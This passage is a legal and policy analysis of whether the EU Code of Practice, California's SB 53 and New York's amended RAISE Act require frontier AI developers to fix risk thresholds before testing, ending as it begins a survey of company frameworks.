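Appendix 3 of the Code sets demanding standards for how developers test. Tests must be valid and reproducible. Testers must try to bring out the model's full ability, at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and check whether the safeguards withstand attack. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. But the Code sets no pass marks for these evaluations. If it did, the order in which a developer wrote its tiers would matter less.

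The glossary in the European Commission's text gives examples of good practice, including large samples, tests of statistical significance, keeping test questions out of the training data, and blinding the people who label answers. It does not mention preregistration, the practice in medicine and psychology of recording the analysis plan before collecting data. The list is open-ended, so the AI Office could argue that rigour includes preregistration. But a developer could follow every listed practice and still decide afterwards what its score meant.

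Rigour does limit a developer's options. The Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, along with how the developer scored them. A developer that disliked its result on one test could run another, but it would still have to report the first result if it was relevant. It could argue, though, about whether that result was worrying.

### Releasing a model by comparison with an older one

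Appendix 2 comes closer to a pass mark. It allows a developer to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model, for a particular systemic risk. The new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, all the model's scores are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
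- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

A model with this status does not need independent external evaluators for that risk. If it has the status for every identified risk, the developer also doesn't have to update its Model Report every six months. The developer must still determine that the risks are acceptable before release, but it can reuse earlier assessments that remain appropriate, so its argument that they are acceptable may rest mostly on the comparison.

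The comparison is partly a criterion set in advance. The rule has been in the Code since July 2025. It specifies a kind of observation, and a developer whose new model scores higher than the reference model loses the lighter treatment. The reference model's scores may also be on record before anyone tests the new model.

The developer still chooses the reference model and the benchmarks and judges which increases are minor. The Code does not require the developer to make these choices before testing. Suppose a new model matches the old one on four benchmarks and beats it by three points on a fifth. The developer could call the increase minor or decide the fifth benchmark was not relevant. Appendix 2 requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, which should make both decisions harder to justify, but the appendix does not give a figure.

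A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference even if its developer never applied an acceptance criterion to it, provided that the developer knows enough about the model and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A comparison with such a model shows that the new model is about as risky as the old one, but the judgement that the old one was safe enough rests largely on the absence of contrary evidence.

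Failing the comparison does not make a model unacceptable. The developer goes back to the full requirements and applies its own tiers.

### Does the Code require commitment before testing?

Several early commentators described the tiers as advance commitments. CSET calls them "defined preemptively". Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback during the Code's drafting, writes in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that companies must "decide in advance which levels of capabilities would be unacceptable". A post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) refers to a developer's "pre-determined acceptance criteria".

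CSET and Papadatos both contrast advance commitment with discretion around the time of deployment. Neither claims that developers must define their tiers before testing. Their reading is right about when a developer first writes its criteria, because the criteria must be in a confirmed Framework at least two weeks before the model first goes on the market. But CSET goes too far in concluding that developers "cannot adjust" their tolerance before a deployment decision. Measure 1.3 lets developers update the Framework and doesn't bar updates during any period before release.

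One could argue for a stronger duty from the Code's structure. Commitment 1 describes a process in which the developer creates the Framework, implements it and then updates it, with evaluations as part of implementation. Commitment 3 says that the parts of risk analysis may overlap, but Commitment 1 says nothing similar about its steps. Measure 4.2 also makes both continued development and release depend on the developer finding the risks acceptable, which it can hardly do without criteria.

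These arguments show that the drafters expected the Framework to come first. They don't establish that it must precede testing, because the Code sets explicit deadlines and ties them to other events. The Code also calls for lighter evaluations throughout the model's lifecycle, which the European Commission says begins at the start of pre-training. Even a developer that follows the Commission's advice may have up to six weeks after its compute estimate to confirm a Framework, so some testing could properly begin before the Framework is confirmed. The Code contains no explicit requirement that developers confirm their tiers before starting the evaluations in Appendix 3, which would have settled the matter.

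The Code is stricter about evidence that arrives after release. Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. The developer must give the AI Office this list by the time of release, even if it has permission to submit the full report up to 15 business days later. If one of the conditions occurs, the developer must update the report and carry out another full risk assessment. For example, a developer might write that its case fails if outside testers get past its safeguards in more than 5% of attempts. This would commit the developer to that figure before it sees the results of testing after release, but the Code also allows much vaguer conditions.

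## What California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose about thresholds

California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a disclosure law. It requires the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Unlike the EU Code, it doesn't require a developer to find the risk acceptable before proceeding. The Act requires developers to describe how they set thresholds, which they can probably do without publishing the thresholds themselves. It also seems to let a developer change a threshold after seeing a test result and publish the change up to 30 days later.

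### The threshold clause

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12(a)* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters. One of these, in paragraph (2), is "defining and assessing thresholds" for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

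Much depends on the word "approaches". A shop can describe how it approaches pricing without publishing a price list. Suppose a developer's framework contained only this about thresholds (the text is invented):

> We set thresholds for biology, cyber and loss of control by asking outside experts what a model would have to do to make a catastrophe materially more likely. Before each release, our safety team compares the model's test results with the thresholds and recommends safeguards.

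The developer probably does need some kind of threshold. Paragraph (2) refers to thresholds "used by" the developer, which assumes that it uses some, and paragraph (3) covers how it applies safeguards based on the results of the assessments under paragraph (2). Paragraph (6) makes an item optional by referring to "any criteria that trigger updates" to the framework, but paragraph (2) has no "any". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the final version of the bill, is some evidence for the opposite reading, because it states that developers simply had to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. A developer that relied entirely on expert judgement might argue that saying so is enough to describe its approach. But the word "whether" does not appear in the threshold clause itself.

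It is much less clear that the developer must publish the thresholds themselves. The invented passage explains who sets them and what the safety team does with the results, but not what a model has to do to reach one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the clause as a requirement for greater transparency "in defining and assessing" thresholds, which doesn't settle the question. The best argument for a duty to publish them comes from the Legislature's findings, which AGORA reproduces. The Legislature found that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. Frameworks without thresholds would do little to fix this. But findings explain why a legislature acted and do not themselves specify what a developer must publish.

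A developer may redact thresholds from the public version of its framework if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

SB 53 does not require the thresholds to be measurable. "Assessing" a threshold implies that somebody can tell whether a model has reached it, but the provision does not require a test, a score or a level of detail. A threshold of "significant help" to an attacker would probably satisfy it.

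The Act does require the framework itself to be in place early. The duties begin when a company starts training a large enough model, so a company that also meets the revenue test must have a published framework from that point, with no grace period. A company could object that AGORA's copy of the Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so the framework has nothing to cover until the run passes that level. But that reading would leave the words about starting a training run with little purpose.

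At that stage, however, the company only needs to describe its approach. It could publish the two invented sentences on the first day of training and choose its thresholds after the final tests.

A developer can bind itself to more than SB 53 requires. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the Act doesn't specify the standards or methods that go into a framework, but a company must follow those it sets out. If a company voluntarily promises in its framework to fix every threshold before testing begins, the Act makes that promise binding.

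### How the Legislature weakened the duty

SB 53 replaced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024), which would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before starting to train a covered model. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to check easily whether the developer had met them. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess it and record the tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The bill would have banned release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable.

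SB 1047 did not use capability thresholds or define "unreasonable" numerically. A developer could therefore have complied without naming a score at which it would stop. It could also have changed its protocol and published the change within 30 days, as under SB 53. But the bill required the protocol to describe in detail how the developer could modify it, and required the developer to keep dated records of its revisions.

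Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, ignored whether people would use them in high-risk settings, and was not based on empirical analysis of how AI was developing. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists SB 1047's pre-training duties among the provisions that SB 53 left out.

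The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 required developers to describe their testing procedures and safeguards "in specific detail", but it did not mention capability thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this was a gap. It cited two recent disclosures in Comment 8 of its analysis, *SB 53*, written for a hearing on 16 July. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to its "High" threshold for biology. Both companies used thresholds to explain how dangerous their models were, so a law that covered only testing procedures would leave out an important part of their reasoning. The committee also argued that outside experts could test a model against a published threshold and check the developer's account.

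Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted amendments that dealt with thresholds directly. The table compares them with the enacted text.

| Subject | Committee amendments, July 2025 | Enacted text, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Description "in specific detail" | Description of how the developer "approaches" each matter |
| Thresholds | The thresholds the developer uses | The approach to defining and assessing thresholds |
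| Deciding whether a model has reached one | How the developer will assess this | Part of the approach to "assessing" |
| Consequence | The actions the developer will take at each threshold | The approach to applying safeguards based on assessments |
| Report at release | Whether the model has reached a threshold, and what the developer did as a result | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
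| Reasons for releasing the model | Required | Not required |
| First time a model reaches a threshold | Report to the Attorney General within 15 days | No report on that ground alone |
| The developer's duty towards its own document | Write, implement and publish it | Write, implement, comply with and publish it |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |

The July text came close to requiring a criterion with specific content. A developer would have had to publish the threshold, how to tell whether a model had reached it, and what action would follow. The text did not require a numerical threshold, and it had the same 30-day rule for publishing changes as the enacted law. But the invented passage would not have met the July requirements, because it contains no threshold and no action tied to a particular one.

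An intermediate version of the bill kept part of this duty. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, developers still had to report whether "any denoted risk thresholds were attained". By then they also had to "comply with" their own protocol. The 5 September version had the wording that is now law. At a hearing six days later, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the bill had come back because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor.

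The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The changes it listed include simpler disclosure requirements and a narrower definition of some reportable incidents, limiting them to those that cause actual harm. The committee did not explain why the duty to publish thresholds was removed. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

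This history is the strongest evidence about what "approaches" means. Legislators replaced a text that plainly required developers to publish their thresholds with one that requires developers to describe how they set thresholds. A court could still find that the change simplified the text but kept its substance. A lawyer could support this reading by citing the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which told senators before their final vote that capability thresholds "must be disclosed in protocols and reports". But that sentence seems to be left over from an earlier version. The bill no longer had "protocols" in that sense, and the same document mentions a power to adjust the bill's scope that the Assembly had already taken away from the Attorney General.

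### From a test result to a release

Under the enacted law, the framework must describe how the developer applies safeguards in response to its assessments, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Neither requirement determines what the decision should be. A developer could find that its model had reached a threshold, judge its safeguards inadequate and deploy the model anyway without breaching section 22757.12, unless its own framework prohibited this or it failed to make the required disclosures.

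The Act's thresholds identify models with dangerous capabilities, but the developer remains free to decide how much risk from such a model it will accept, so the thresholds are not risk acceptance criteria. The Legislature seems to have understood this, since it acknowledges in its findings, as they appear in AGORA's copy, that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care".

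A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the developer conducted under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and other steps it took to fulfil the framework. A system card can serve as the report. Because the developer may publish the report "concurrently with" deployment, the public may first see the results when the model is already available.

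The report does not have to state explicitly whether the model reached a threshold. If the framework defines a threshold and the developer tested for it, an honest summary of the results should include that finding. But the summary can be short, and if the threshold is unpublished, readers may learn only that the developer found its safeguards sufficient.

A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, but it must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

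### Moving a threshold after the result

In a hypothetical case, a large developer publishes a framework in January. Under the framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it solves 50% of a named set of challenges, and the developer commits to restricting such a model's cyber functions to vetted users before deploying it. Later that year, a new model scores 57%. The developer raises the threshold to 65% and releases the model without the restriction.

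| Day | What the developer does | Is this a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Records the 57% score | No, provided it takes any step that the framework requires at once |
| 3 | Raises the threshold from 50% to 65% | Only if it breaks the framework's own rules for making changes |
| 5 | Publishes its transparency report and deploys the model | Probably not, but this depends on which version of the framework counts |
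| 33 | Publishes the new framework with a justification | No: this is the last day allowed |

It is hard to say whether the developer complied with its framework on day 5, but arguably it did not. Subdivision (a) describes a single document that the developer writes, follows and publishes, and on day 5 the only published framework was the January one, which prohibited this release. If an unpublished version counts, a developer can escape any commitment by editing the document privately and publishing the edit a month later, and the requirement to "comply with" the framework would do little to protect the public.

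The argument for the developer rests on subdivision (b)(2), which gives a developer that "makes a material modification" to its framework 30 days to publish "the modified frontier AI framework". The wording implies that the framework changes before the developer publishes it. If changes took effect only on publication, there would be little need for a deadline. This reading fits the text better, so the developer probably broke no clause simply by acting in this order, though a court that gave more weight to the Act's purpose could disagree.

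Several changes to the facts would make a breach much easier to establish:

- **The framework has a stricter procedure for changes.** It might require the board's approval, or promise that no change will take effect before publication. Paragraph (6) requires the developer to describe how it approaches updates, and it must comply with what it writes.
- **The framework required immediate action.** If it told staff to restrict internal access within 24 hours of a result above 50%, the developer had to do so on day 1, before it changed the rule.
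- **The transparency report left out or disguised the result.** The developer must summarise the results of its assessments. A claim that the model was "below our threshold", with no mention that the threshold had moved, could also fall under the Act's ban on materially misleading statements.
- **The developer published late or gave no reason.** Publication on day 34 would miss the deadline, as would a new framework without a justification on day 33.

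SB 53 sets a 30-day deadline that starts when a developer modifies its framework. A surprising test result does not start the deadline on its own. The National Law Review says a developer must update the framework "within 30 days of any material change", which could be misread as a duty to revise it after such a result.

If the transparency report gives the 57% score, anyone who compares it with the January framework between day 5 and day 33 will see an apparent violation. The developer may not publish its explanation until 28 days after the model's release. The Act does not require the new version to state when the developer made the change, so readers may be unable to tell whether it came before or after the release. The EU Code does require a date. The Act also sets no standard for the justification, so saying that the test overstated the danger would probably be enough.

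A developer with a vaguer framework could more easily change its threshold without telling the public. Suppose it had published only the two sentences about asking experts and comparing results, and kept the 50% threshold in an internal document. Raising the threshold to 65% would not change the published framework, so the developer could argue that it had no modification to publish or justify.

The July amendments would not have stopped the developer from raising its threshold on day 3. But under that text, reaching a threshold for the first time was a "critical safety incident", so if the day 0 result was the first to do so, the developer would still have had to report it to the Attorney General by day 15. The developer would also have had to publish its reasons for deploying the model on day 5. Under SB 1047, the main question would have been whether the model posed an unreasonable risk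 of critical harm, and moving an internal threshold would not have changed the answer.

### The dispute over disclosure

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* concludes that the Act "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It scores the Act against ten principles for governing AI and finds partial alignment with three, vague alignment with five and none with two. It rates alignment on safety as "vague", in part because the Act does not prohibit the deployment of dangerous models. On accountability, it criticizes the Act for not requiring independent audits of developers. Some of the low marks are for matters such as rights over training data, which have little to do with catastrophic risk, so the overall score is not a good measure of the threshold clause.

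SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks and summarise actual results, so the criticism that it covers only "intentions" slightly understates the Act. The criticism is largely right about thresholds, though, because a developer need only describe how it intends to set them, and a duty to follow a general description rules out very little.

The Act's defenders say it is too early for the state to prescribe more. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so rigid technical rules would address hypothetical harms and hinder experimentation. It adds that disclosure should give legislators the information to write better rules later. Singer and Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, make a similar case for a flexible law whose details companies can fill in as they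 establish best practices. Their article discloses that Singer was a lead writer of the expert report on which the Act draws.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as turning a patchwork of voluntary commitments into legal duties with penalties for an estimated five to eight companies. These companies must now publish a framework, even if they had never done so before, and they face legal risk if they ignore it.

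These are good reasons not to write a biology or cyber threshold into a statute, but weaker reasons to let developers keep their own thresholds private. The July amendments let each developer choose its threshold and required it to publish the choice. If the purpose of the law is to collect evidence for future rules, legislators would learn more from a threshold, a result and the action that followed than from a general account of how a safety team works. The Reason Foundation itself worries that the Act's reports could become a formality, particularly the regular summaries of risk from internal use.

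The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had made a stronger objection in July, while arguing for independent audits. It wrote that transparency is meaningful only with "a clear standard of accountability", and compared developers that assess themselves to students grading their own exams. The Legislature then removed both the audit requirement and the duty to publish thresholds.

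The final wording also gives developers a reason to be vague. It requires much less detail than the July text, but it requires developers to comply with what they publish, which the July text did not expressly do. A developer that publishes a threshold of "50% on this test" risks a penalty if it ignores that threshold, while one that publishes only a process makes far fewer commitments it could violate. Concern for reputation may, however, encourage developers to be specific. The expert group hoped that public disclosure would start a "race to the top", because outsiders would notice when a company fell behind its competitors. Outsiders can compare thresholds only if companies publish them. A developer that has signed the EU Code must write measurable tiers in any case, but the Code entitles the AI Office, not the public, to the unredacted Framework.

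## New York's RAISE Act before and after its 2026 amendment

The RAISE Act, as first enacted, barred developers from deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of very large harm. Three months later, New York replaced it with a version largely copied from California's SB 53. Neither version requires developers to set a risk acceptance criterion before testing. The amended Act requires more detail than SB 53 and lets a state office write rules that might later cover thresholds. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 no developer has had to publish a framework under it.

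### The version signed in December 2025

The original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computation for such models. Each needed a "safety and security protocol" that had to, among other things, "describe in detail the testing procedure" for evaluating whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways, such as with a biological weapon. A company could not deploy a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

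In one sense the statute supplied the acceptance criterion, because "unreasonable risk" was in the law before anyone tested a model and a developer could not change it to suit a result. But the Act did not define "unreasonable", so a developer could not tell from the text which result would make a release unlawful. A court would have had to decide that afterwards.

It is less clear whether the developer also had to write its own criterion. The word "threshold" does not appear in the bill, and a developer could have listed its tests without naming a score that would concern it. One can argue that it did have to write one, because it had to describe "in detail" its procedure for finding out whether a risk was unreasonable, and such a procedure is incomplete without some way of getting from the results to a verdict. This argument is stronger than the equivalent one under SB 53, because the New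 York text specified the question that the tests had to answer. A developer could still have replied that its procedure ended with a panel of experts using their judgement.

The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact it to protect trade secrets and for a few other reasons. The attorney general could ask for a copy with almost nothing redacted.

All these duties applied "before deploying a frontier model", and evaluating a model did not count as deploying it. A developer could therefore have written the protocol after finishing its tests. The bill referred to assessments required by the protocol, which suggests that the protocol would come first, but it did not require that order. "Deploy" also covered a company's own use of a model for anything except development, evaluation or legal compliance. If staff began using a new model for office work in March, the protocol was due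 then, even if customers did not get the model until June.

The bill was stronger on records. It required the developer to keep the "records and dates of any updates or revisions" to its protocol, and enough detail about its tests and results for others to repeat the tests. An investigator with both sets of records could often have worked out whether the developer had changed its protocol after seeing test results.

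### The amendment

Governor Hochul signed this text only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that used much of California's wording and kept some of the original provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The phrase "unreasonable risk" was open to that objection, but the amendment removed the phrase instead of defining it.

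The original Act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026. Eight days after that date, Hochul signed the amendment that moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. Read literally, the ban on unreasonable risk was in force for those eight days, and a company that deployed a frontier model during them needed a protocol. This gap looks like an accident of scheduling, and it does not affect what developers must do from January 2027.

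### The threshold clause beside California's

As amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the RAISE Act requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework covering ten matters. Its threshold clause differs from California's only in its opening words.

| Part of the clause | New York, as amended | California |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework does | "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" | "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" |
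| The activity it describes | "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" | The same words |
| What the thresholds are for | Identifying and assessing whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | The same words |
| Tiers | "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds" | The same words |

The phrase "in detail" matters most. It probably comes from the original bill, where it applied only to the testing procedure, but in the amended Act it applies to all ten matters. California's legislators, by contrast, removed the words "in specific detail" from SB 53 before passing it. "Handles" may also refer to what a developer does, while "approaches" could mean a general attitude, but the word choice is weak evidence of a difference in meaning.

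The hypothetical two-sentence framework from the SB 53 discussion, in which a developer consults outside experts and its safety team compares results with thresholds, would probably not meet New York's requirements. It doesn't identify the tests or explain how the team compares their results with the thresholds. A developer could fix that by specifying the tests, the experts' qualifications and the committee that makes the decision, without stating the score at which a model reaches the threshold.

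It is uncertain whether New York would accept this. The developer could point out that the Act calls for detail about how developers handle "defining and assessing" thresholds, and that legislators could have asked for the thresholds themselves, as California's did in July 2025. The counterargument is that a developer cannot describe in detail how it checks a model against a threshold without stating the threshold. The counterargument seems somewhat stronger, because a reader could not follow the assessment without knowing the threshold. But the Act also penalizes breaches of this duty, which gives a court some reason to read the duty narrowly.

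Lawyers and legislators have described the clause differently. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) uses California's verb for both states, saying that New York's framework describes how the developer "approaches" the topics it covers. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the duty to describe safety plans in detail as one of the protections that go beyond California's. An announcement by a law's supporters is weak evidence of what the law means, but the statute does contain the extra words.

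Even on the more demanding reading, the clause concerns disclosure. Like SB 53, the amended Act does not require developers to make their thresholds measurable or to define acceptable risk. The framework must cover "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy", but the developer still decides whether to deploy.

### What New York lost and gained

| | Signed in December 2025 | As amended |
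|---|---|---|
| Is there a criterion for acceptable risk? | Yes, in the statute: no "unreasonable risk" | No, unless the developer's framework has one |
| What must the developer publish about its criteria? | Its testing procedure, in detail | How it handles thresholds, in detail |
| When must the document exist? | Before deployment | From 1 January 2027, or the start of training if later |
| Must the criterion precede testing? | No | No |
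| What record must it make of changes? | Dated records of every revision | A new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| What happens to test results? | The developer keeps them on file | The developer publishes a summary at release |

The main thing the amendment removed was a standard outside the developer's control. In the earlier example, a developer raises its cyber threshold after its model scores 57%. Under the original Act, the attorney general could still have argued that the release was unlawful because the risk was unreasonable, and could have used the dated revision as evidence. The amended Act has the same 30-day clause as SB 53, so the developer has the same defence as in California.

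The original standard might also have encouraged developers to set criteria in advance, though it did not require them to. A company accused of taking an unreasonable risk would have wanted to show a dated threshold, the reasons for it and a test result below it. The amended Act, like SB 53, gives companies more reason to be vague.

The amendment also strengthened the Act in some ways. The amended Act mentions thresholds and requires developers to comply with what they publish. It also requires the document earlier, because it covers companies that have begun training their first frontier model, while the original covered only those that had already trained one. The public will also see at least a summary of the results, which the original let developers keep in their files.

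### What the new office could require

The amended Act creates an office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. California has no agency with comparable power to write rules about frameworks.

Section 1429 gives the office two powers. It may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", and it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The examples given include "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". No rule on thresholds exists yet, but the text gives some idea of how far one could go:

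- **Publishing the thresholds.** The office could define "in detail" to include each threshold, the test for it and the result that counts as reaching it. This seems well within its powers, although developers could still redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information.
- **Dating them.** It could require an adoption date for each threshold and a copy of every new framework. State officials would then hold a record that the developer could not alter later.
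- **Making them measurable.** This is more doubtful. The Act covers thresholds "used by" the developer, and a rule about which kinds it may use would regulate more than disclosure.
- **Setting them before testing.** This would be harder still to defend, since it would dictate how a company organises its research. The office could get much of the benefit by making developers report whether they had adopted or changed any threshold after seeing the results they applied it to.

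A developer could challenge even the first two by arguing that permission to "consider" requirements does not include the power to impose them. The general power to implement the Act is a reasonable answer, at least for a rule that explains what "in detail" means. A rule that brought back the ban on unreasonable risk would almost certainly fail, because the Legislature repealed that ban.

The office could also ask for thresholds through registration. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". The developer must renew the statement whenever that information materially changes, so each material change to the thresholds would require a new filing. However, the Act's list of contents for the statement covers only the company's identity,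 addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer could object that thresholds do not belong there.

In September 2026, Hochul announced the appointment of the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. She also said she would look for ways to build on the Act. Her ideas include an AI "kill switch", which would be a safeguard rather than a rule about thresholds (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

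By late November the office had opened its registration portal and issued guidance on filing dates. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide in the National Law Review, describes both but mentions no rule on the content of thresholds. Under the guidance, developers must file their summaries of risk from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter. These confidential filings could show when a developer learned of a worrying result, sometimes before the model's release.

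The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new state research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. The Act requires companies only to publish their frameworks, so they would submit them regularly only if a rule required it or they chose to cooperate.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Federal law could override the New York duty before it becomes clear how much detail the duty requires. The attempts so far have come from the executive branch, and none is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law displaces conflicting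 state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the Commission has no such authority.

The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over the state's law on discrimination by AI systems. The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) explains that the department relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which has little to do with thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI also argued that Colorado's disclosure duties compelled it to speak and that the state was regulating conduct outside its borders. Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on these two arguments, and a developer could try both against New York.

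The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, bears more directly on thresholds. The bill would require large developers to publish and comply with frameworks. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to set "minimum requirements" for those frameworks, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). These requirements could include specific thresholds, or they could go no further than California's.

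As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). New York's threshold clause is a risk transparency duty. The word "new" might exempt an Act already enacted, but a later DIGIT rule requiring dated thresholds would be more likely to be blocked. At a debate in December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to the bill's three-year limit on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

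On 19 November Trahan proposed a different approach that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. She has not released the full text. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear how they will approach AI policy. Under Trahan's proposal, New York's clause would add little if federal rules required developers to publish measurable thresholds. If federal rules required only a general description, someone would have to decide whether the words "in detail" make New York's law more protective.

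## The thresholds written into compliance frameworks in 2025 and 2026

The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers choose their own thresholds, so the effect of these instruments depends on what developers write. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta define dangerous biological and cyber abilities mainly in words. Meta also gives a test score for hacking, but reaching it only leads to harder tests, which determine the model's risk level. In 2025, xAI published two numerical limits, which covered how its models respond to requests and pressure rather than what they can do. Its June 2026 framework contains neither limit.

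### The documents and the laws they serve

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. The company was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the framework also serves "other regulatory requirements". The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and it has tiers for evaluating what a model can do. The announcement does not give the wording of the tiers.

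On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code. The AI Office may therefore hold a fuller version. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), an entry in a tracker of companies' terms, lists only formatting changes to the framework's web page in September 2026.

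Google DeepMind and Meta each have a single framework. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026, updating a policy first published in 2024. It borrows some terms from the Code, such as "risk acceptance determination". Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced an earlier Frontier AI Framework. Meta presented it with a safety report on its model Muse Spark, and Fortune (2026) already mentioned the updated framework in its coverage of the model's release on 8 April. Meta has not signed the Code, but its framework fits SB 53 well because it provides for a report at each release, explanations of redactions, and summaries of internal-use risk for the authorities.

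xAI has published three versions. The first, which xAI (2025) called a Risk Management Framework, is dated 20 August 2025. The second has the date 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and in it xAI (2025) declares that the document complies with that law. The third took effect on 30 June 2026, and xAI (2026) refers in its footnotes to the EU Code.

METR's December 2025 list of published safety policies includes one from Microsoft and one from Amazon, but none from Mistral. All three companies have signed the Code. Any of them that has a model with systemic risk must give the AI Office a Framework, but doesn't have to publish the full text.

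### Biological and chemical thresholds

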